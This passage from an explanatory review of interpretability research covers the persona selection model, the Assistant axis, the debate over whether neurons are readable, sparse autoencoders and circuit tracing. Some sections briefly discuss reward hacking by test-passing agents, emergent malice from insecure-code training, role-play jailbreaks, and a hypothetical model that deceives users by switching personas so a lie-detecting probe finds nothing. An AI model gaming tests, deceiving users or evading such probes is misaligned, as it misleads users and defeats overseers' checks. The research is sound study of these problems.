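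Averaging several attempts reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. When the team combined answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts. This works well for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't average over other attempts.

### Does inconsistency mean there is no hidden goal?

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replies that their paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. He argues that its experiments could not support conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results.

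This objection seems right about goals. On a science test, bias means leaning towards a particular wrong answer, perhaps because the model has learned a false fact, which doesn't mean it is pursuing a goal. Conversely, an agent set on passing a test by any means might exploit a different flaw on each attempt, so its code would vary a great deal even though its aim stayed the same.

Two other posts criticise the measure itself. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could also explain the results. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length, but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies, into a single number.

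Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, has defended it in online comments. He expects that measuring simple quantities as models grow will predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The length result does seem useful for prediction, because it suggests where repeated attempts will disagree. Extending it to goals would need tasks that show what a model is aiming at, which exam questions with known answers don't do.

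Inconsistent answers are less of an obstacle to explaining a model than they sound. The model is the same on every attempt, and its answers vary mainly because a program picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. An explanation has to cover those probabilities and how an early difference in wording changes what follows, but it doesn't need a new mechanism for every answer.

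### The assistant as a character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a theory of why assistants seem to have a steady character in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many real people and fictional characters, which they call personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves.

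The theory predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. This fits the finding that models trained on insecure code became broadly malicious, but not when users in the training data had asked for the insecure code. It also fits an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

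Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to play the Assistant and failing, just as a novelist's mistake about chemistry can end up in a character's dialogue. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Nearly any behaviour fits if human-like behaviour counts as good acting and strange behaviour as bad acting, unless there is an independent way to tell what the model was trying to do.

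Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the theory explains. At one extreme, the network may be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it may have alien aims and play the Assistant only while doing so serves them. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas.

They illustrate this switching with a hypothetical model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would deceive users, but in the second case neither character lies, so a probe that detects a character's intention to lie might find nothing.

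Some evidence suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than its own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Before assistant training, the model typically favoured neither side across 50 variants of the message. The preference affected behaviour outside a questionnaire, which did not happen in Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, though the models and tasks were different.

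### A direction for the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. As in the work on malicious answers and emotions, they then subtracted one average from another, here the model's average activations in the roles from those in its normal replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant axis, lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Consultants and reviewers are near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are at the other.

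Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply when prompted to play a harmful character. In two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, steering towards the Assistant produced text about supportive jobs such as therapist and consultant, which suggests that the Assistant developed from human characters the models had already learned.

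The character can shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well (it explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation) but hardly predicted the change since the previous reply. The models may therefore be reacting mostly to what the user has just written, and appear to drift gradually because the conversations become steadily more personal.

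Distance from the Assistant goes with harmful replies, but loosely. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. To limit the drift, the team set a minimum value τ for the activation along the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If h · v is 2 and the minimum is 5, the bracket gives −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises h · v to 5. If h · v is above 5, the formula changes nothing. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other skills.

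The axis is good evidence that part of an assistant's character corresponds to something simple inside the model, but the axis is only a small part of what the model computes. Together, all the main directions separating the roles account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. The rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the replies, and even a perfect understanding of the character would not explain how the model solves an equation.

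### The same picture from two different networks

A steady character lets people predict a model's behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. But orderly behaviour can come from a disorderly mechanism. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) gives an example.

Kumar and colleagues used small networks that draw pictures. Such a network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. One of these networks drew a skull. The researchers used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were almost identical.

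The networks were very different internally. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, while the rest of the face stayed intact. Changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways unrelated to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes in separate pieces what it could compute once, and entangled because each piece affects things that should be independent.

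Two networks could, for example, draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. One could compute a single function of the distance from the centre line, g(|x|), and use it for both sides. The other could learn a separate function for each side. Changing a weight in g alters both eyes together, whereas changing a weight in the second network may alter only one.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but the skull experiment doesn't show that they do. Each trained network had to match only one image, so nothing in its training rewarded a reusable representation of an eye or a mouth. A language model has to handle an enormous variety of text, and reusable representations could help with that. Ordinary training by gradient descent can also produce orderly internal structure, as it did with the circles in the networks that learned modular addition.

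Someone who explains an assistant by its character can reasonably claim to predict much of its everyday behaviour and to know which traits to look for in its activations. Marks and colleagues argue that this makes a model's internals easier to audit, because its dangerous traits should resemble human ones such as ambition or resentment. They add that researchers may mostly find features that assistants share with characters in text because those features are the easiest to find.

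Steady behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, but that is no reason to dismiss a direction that researchers have found and tested, such as the Assistant axis. Erratic behaviour doesn't mean that a mechanism is hard to read, either. For example, a model that follows the simple rule of answering "A" whenever two outcomes seem equally good will contradict itself each time someone swaps their order.

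## Do individual neurons have readable meanings?

An obvious way to explain a network is to work out what each neuron responds to, and then how the neurons combine. Interpretability researchers began this way, but many gave up because neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped persuade them to give up argued that they had all misread the evidence. Other researchers have since tested neurons in current language models and got better results than most people expected, though the results depend a good deal on what counts as a neuron's meaning.

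### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in this model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The neuron does not seem to detect a property that cats and cars share. If it detected sleekness, for example, it should also respond to ferrets and snakes. Researchers generated images that activated neurons like this one as strongly as possible, and the images showed cats and cars but no sign of a common property.

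Neurons in language models looked even less readable. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

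### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, in which overlapping features share neurons. With two neurons, for example, we can treat their activations as coordinates on a sheet of paper and each feature as a direction from the centre. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction to the subject, describes two neurons that represent five concepts this way, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". If the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart.

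The network reads a feature by multiplying each activation by that feature's matching coordinate and adding the products. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, each reading is the cosine of the angle between feature 1 and the feature in question:

readings = 1, cos 72°, cos 144°, cos 144°, cos 72°

= 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, it gets 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the other four. This identifies the right feature, even though five features share two neurons.

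The method fails when the wrong two features are active together. With features 1 and 3 both active, the readings are:

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50

After the same subtraction, only feature 2 remains, although it was never there.

How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 2 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active half the time, about 84 per cent do. Giving each neuron a single feature avoids the confusion but loses three of the five features. Overlap is therefore the better choice only when features are rare. Anthropic researchers saw this in a small network trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the network used neurons for single features when many features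 were active at once, and packed in more features as they became rarer.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, so features can overlap much less. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03.

Superposition would explain why neurons are hard to describe. In the pentagon, for example, the first neuron responds to all five features, with activations of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Researchers who accepted this explanation stopped trying to describe neurons and looked for the underlying directions, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

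But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store just two features along the diagonals, so that "dog" raises both activations and "heart" raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45° would separate the features perfectly. A neuron can also look polysemantic because it detects something the investigator has no word for.

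### A co-discoverer changes his mind

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that neurons are the right place to look after all. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, adds that the neuron also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spreading water jets of a fireboat, while round shapes suppress it. The older method missed this because it built an image from scratch to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and cats and dogs were so common in the training data that whiskers and fur appeared in the image. The V-shape reading is better tested than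 the original because it implies that specific objects other than cats and cars should activate the neuron, and they do.

The other famous example in *Zoom In* was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

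Cammarata argues that neurons respond to such varied things because they develop new meanings from old ones during training, not because unrelated features share neurons to save space. He calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its two main triggers were unrelated.

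A short chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so this idea would explain nothing if investigators could only invent the chains afterwards. Leiphone describes a neuron that first responded to yellow rapeseed flowers, spread to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. The idea can be tested because training programs can save copies of a network as it learns, and the copies show whether the meanings appeared in that order. Cammarata says they do in every case he has watched. Even then, a person who wants to use the neuron has to know about both the flowers and the broccoli, so knowing its history makes the neuron less mysterious but not necessarily easier to describe.

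He also retrained the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he added design improvements that later researchers had introduced for other reasons, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

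In the most extreme version, according to Leiphone, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to ten and trained the network again. The ten neurons were all readable but broader, and one of them detected curves at angles that ten separate neurons had previously covered. This counts against the superposition hypothesis, since superposition should be strongest when a layer has so few neurons, though perhaps less than it seems to. In the standard toy model, features occur independently of each other, so merging two of them gains nothing, but curves at neighbouring angles look alike, so merging them into one broad detector loses little.

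Other work on old image classifiers fits his account less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network and found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata's complaint about InceptionV1's design concerns its late layers, so it doesn't explain this result. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an even older classifier, neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A defender of neurons could reasonably reply that modern designs have fixed the problem.

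### What the 90 per cent figure counts

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Most current language models use a neuron that multiplies two numbers:

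activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input from the residual stream, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3, the first factor is about 2.9, and the activation is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −5, the first factor is close to zero, and so is the activation in both cases. The neuron can therefore have a large positive activation on one set of inputs and a large negative activation on a very different set.

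Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look simpler. A neuron that went positive for the Titanic and negative for Python code would count as two poles with one main role each, although most people in 2020 would have called the neuron polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles had one main role and a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main role at each pole, which is still a large majority.

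Cammarata warns against relying on the number, which depends on several choices. The most important is how weak an activation to count. His Titanic neuron fires strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, and whether that is one function or three is partly a matter of taste. An automatic tool had also attributed unrelated functions to this neuron because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

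The 90 per cent figure also isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. For the older figure, a written explanation had to predict a neuron's activation numerically, across both weak and strong activations. The newer figure is based on judgements of whether a neuron's activity, mostly its strong activity, has a common theme. Some of the improvement must come from better tools and newer models, but some comes from the test being easier.

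Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Were researchers measuring the right thing?

Evidence in favour of neurons had begun to appear before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point to a mistake in how earlier studies compared neurons with sparse autoencoders. In the MLP formula, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, the neurons are the outputs of σ, but the earlier studies used the outputs of W₂, which mix the neurons' contributions together. Applying σ to each neuron separately favours distinct roles for individual neurons, but not for the mixed outputs.

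They tested this on sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for the model's choice. This set was about a hundred times smaller when they used the neurons themselves instead of the mixed numbers. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, about 200 neurons were enough. When the team replaced all the other neurons' activations with their averages, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. When they replaced only those 200, the preference nearly vanished.

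Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with short, regular sentences, so the result shows that neurons can be good units of explanation, not that they always are. But it removes one of the main reasons to think they couldn't be.

### Testing neurons in a current model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In this model, the chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent.

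That is a small rise. If the loss is 2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. A 2.9 per cent rise in the loss lowers this to 12.8 per cent. But an average can hide larger damage in rare places. A rise of 0.058 on every token produces the same average as a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred, which would severely damage the model's predictions of those tokens.

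The result is some evidence against the kind of storage in the pentagon. In that example, features 3 and 4 both give the first neuron an activation of −0.81, and differ only in the second neuron, at 0.59 and −0.59. Setting the weaker activation to zero makes the two features identical. If the model relied on many faint activations in this way, removing 92.2 per cent of activations should have done far more harm. But features could still overlap among the 320 neurons left in each layer, which is a large number.

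Neurons once looked confusing partly because their responses are most varied when their activations are weak, and the model mostly doesn't depend on weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range of values across texts.

Tigges and colleagues next sorted the occasions on which a neuron fires by circuit, meaning which earlier parts of the model drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

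AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, where the activation was strong. Putting these estimates in place of the real activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, counting only damage that such a repair could undo.
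- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest. Random text seldom mentions any American state, so the description "names of American states" would score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a fairer comparison. The third test is impressive, but it concerns what activates a neuron most, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would pass if an example of a cat activated it strongly enough. The second test is the most demanding because it penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

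These results depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still be accurate on gibberish, jailbreaks and other unusual inputs.

### Many triggers, one output

Another way to give a neuron a meaning is to ask what it adds to the residual stream. However many things activate a neuron, it always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation:

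contribution = activation × v

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines these contributions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely, both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers are as strange as those of the neuron for cats and cars, but its effect on the output is simple. An automatic description of its triggers doesn't mention "John".

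A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers. Earlier work had suggested that each layer uses its own code, which would make a label for a neuron's output in one layer little help in the next.

Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons at once. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still see how the model recalled it. Shone and Dunlap also tried using neurons in safety audits, as they describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

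The 1 per cent figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. A neuron can add a single clear concept even if nobody can summarise what triggers it. The new evidence is encouraging for explaining what a neuron did in one answer, which requires knowing only its output. Predicting when the neuron will act requires knowing its triggers as well.

### Is superposition somewhere else?

Language models could have superposition even if their neurons are clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like it occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The pressure to share space is far greater in the stream because it is much narrower. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers at each position, and the model's roughly 459,000 neurons all read from it and write to it. She also argues that overlap everywhere would create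 too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. She adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have not all come round. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still described neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context. Their main point applies even if the neurons are clean. The strength of the direct connection from one neuron to a later one is:

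connection = v₁ · w₂

Here v₁ is what the first neuron adds to the stream, and w₂ is the list of weights the second neuron applies to the stream. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about one part in 64, so every neuron has small accidental connections to a great many others. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights, and some can be large. Two neurons that are never active on the same text may appear strongly connected, even though the connection does nothing in practice. Interpreting the connections is therefore a separate problem from interpreting the neurons.

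### Bigger models use more neurons

Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP instead of a few chosen experts.

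Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four dense families:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
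| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The same post gives reason to think that Goodfire's model looked cleaner than it is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that every token uses, and Tigges and colleagues did not apply their rule to it. When the shared expert is included, the rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent, though 12 per cent would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together.

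The other reason is that when the router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, that expert's neurons will seem to respond to only one kind of thing. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

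The post's data do not establish the claim in its title. Each neuron could have a clear meaning even in a model that needs 286,000 of them for one token. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim. If that claim is true, a reader with a perfect set of labels would still have to find out which combinations of neurons matter, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

### Readable parts and the whole

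Several critics of the essay made this point more than they disputed the labels. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting of their reactions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier.

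Potts's first complaint was fair in October, when the essay offered preliminary audits and promised the details later. It is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, though these cover one model and come from the same company. His second complaint seems too strong. Researchers who can study a model's own neurons still have work to do, but it is easier because they don't have to train a second network first and then worry about what it left out.

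Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's working researchers can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many of its parts have a recognisable theme. It is hard to say how anyone would measure Hilton's figure precisely. Cammarata says that his finding is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

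So researchers still disagree about individual neurons, including how many have a single theme on independent tests as well as Goodfire's own, whether weak activations can safely be ignored, and whether a theme that developed over several steps counts as one meaning. Better experiments could settle most of this within a year or two. Nobody in the dispute claims that a list of labelled neurons would explain a whole model. The dispute over modular addition shows why, since researchers can describe single neurons in those small networks without agreeing on the algorithm.

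## What can current tools show inside a model?

Current tools can show many of the concepts active inside a model at a given moment and, less often, the steps between a prompt and the next token. Some tools analyse units other than neurons, because a single neuron often seems to mix unrelated concepts. Others turn activations into words. Researchers can also train a new model whose parts are simple from the start.

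### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of features and tries to rebuild each of a model's activations from as few of them as possible. For an activation x, it computes:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder, which gives every feature in the dictionary a strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are off. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower this loss:

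loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features, and λ sets the price. (Each direction has length 1 here. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty for free by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.)

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and that the dictionary contains "French", with direction (1, 0), and "legal", with direction (0, 1). A French contract produces the activation (3, 4), and λ is 0.2. If the encoder copies the two numbers and subtracts 0.1 from each, then:

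f = (2.9, 3.9)

x̂ = (2.9, 3.9)

loss = 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2 × (2.9 + 3.9) = 1.38

A perfect copy would have no reconstruction error but a penalty of 1.40. Training therefore prefers a slightly wrong reconstruction that understates both features.

Early sparse autoencoders worked on very small language models, but it was unclear whether they would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The most famous feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

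The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some researchers call this "dark matter". It may include concepts too rare for the dictionary to learn. A bigger dictionary helps, but about 65 per cent of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

A dictionary can also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. Suppose the one above gains a third feature, "French law", with direction (0.6, 0.8). With a strength of 4.9, this feature alone rebuilds the contract's activation as (2.94, 3.92):

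loss = 0.06² + 0.08² + 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.99

That is well below 1.38, so training favours switching "French" off whenever the text is a French contract. Someone who used the "French" feature to find French text would then miss all the French contracts. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

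In feature splitting, one concept turns into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some. Features also became narrower as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary therefore explains more of the activation but breaks up the concepts people care about.

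Barez and colleagues add that dictionaries contain duplicate features and that training a dictionary twice with different random seeds can produce different features. Dictionaries are therefore underspecified, much like the models themselves. A feature that appears in one dictionary but not another may still be useful, but it is hard to argue that it is a basic part of the model.

### Circuit tracing

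A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to show this by replacing the MLPs with something easier to follow. The replacement, a transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding a single activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

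predicted output of MLP l = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here aₖ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖₗ holds the directions in which they write to layer l. The training loss again combines squared error with a sparsity penalty.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

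To study a particular prompt, the researchers add whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer as an "error node" and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

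influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If "Texas" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to "say Austin", it contributes 0.8. The sum of all contributions to "say Austin" determines whether it becomes active. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, running from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. An automatic pruning step typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers sort related features into groups by hand. The clean diagrams in their papers show these groups.

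### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

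In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the "Texas" features and the features promoting capitals activated "say Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team checked the graph by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

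In the most convincing test, the team replaced the "Texas" features in the first prompt with "California" features from a second prompt, which asked about Oakland instead of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the model must have been using the state as a middle step. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, but some required a larger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

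### Planning a rhyme

Although a language model produces one token at a time, it seems able to consider rhymes before it starts a line of verse, rather than only when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Their graph of the model's computation showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

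These features also influenced words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" feature made the model more likely to write "like", which set up a comparison that could end with a rabbit. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the team added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. In the "grab it" poem, this kind of intervention had no effect at any token other than the line break.

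Researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned words in the other poems, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

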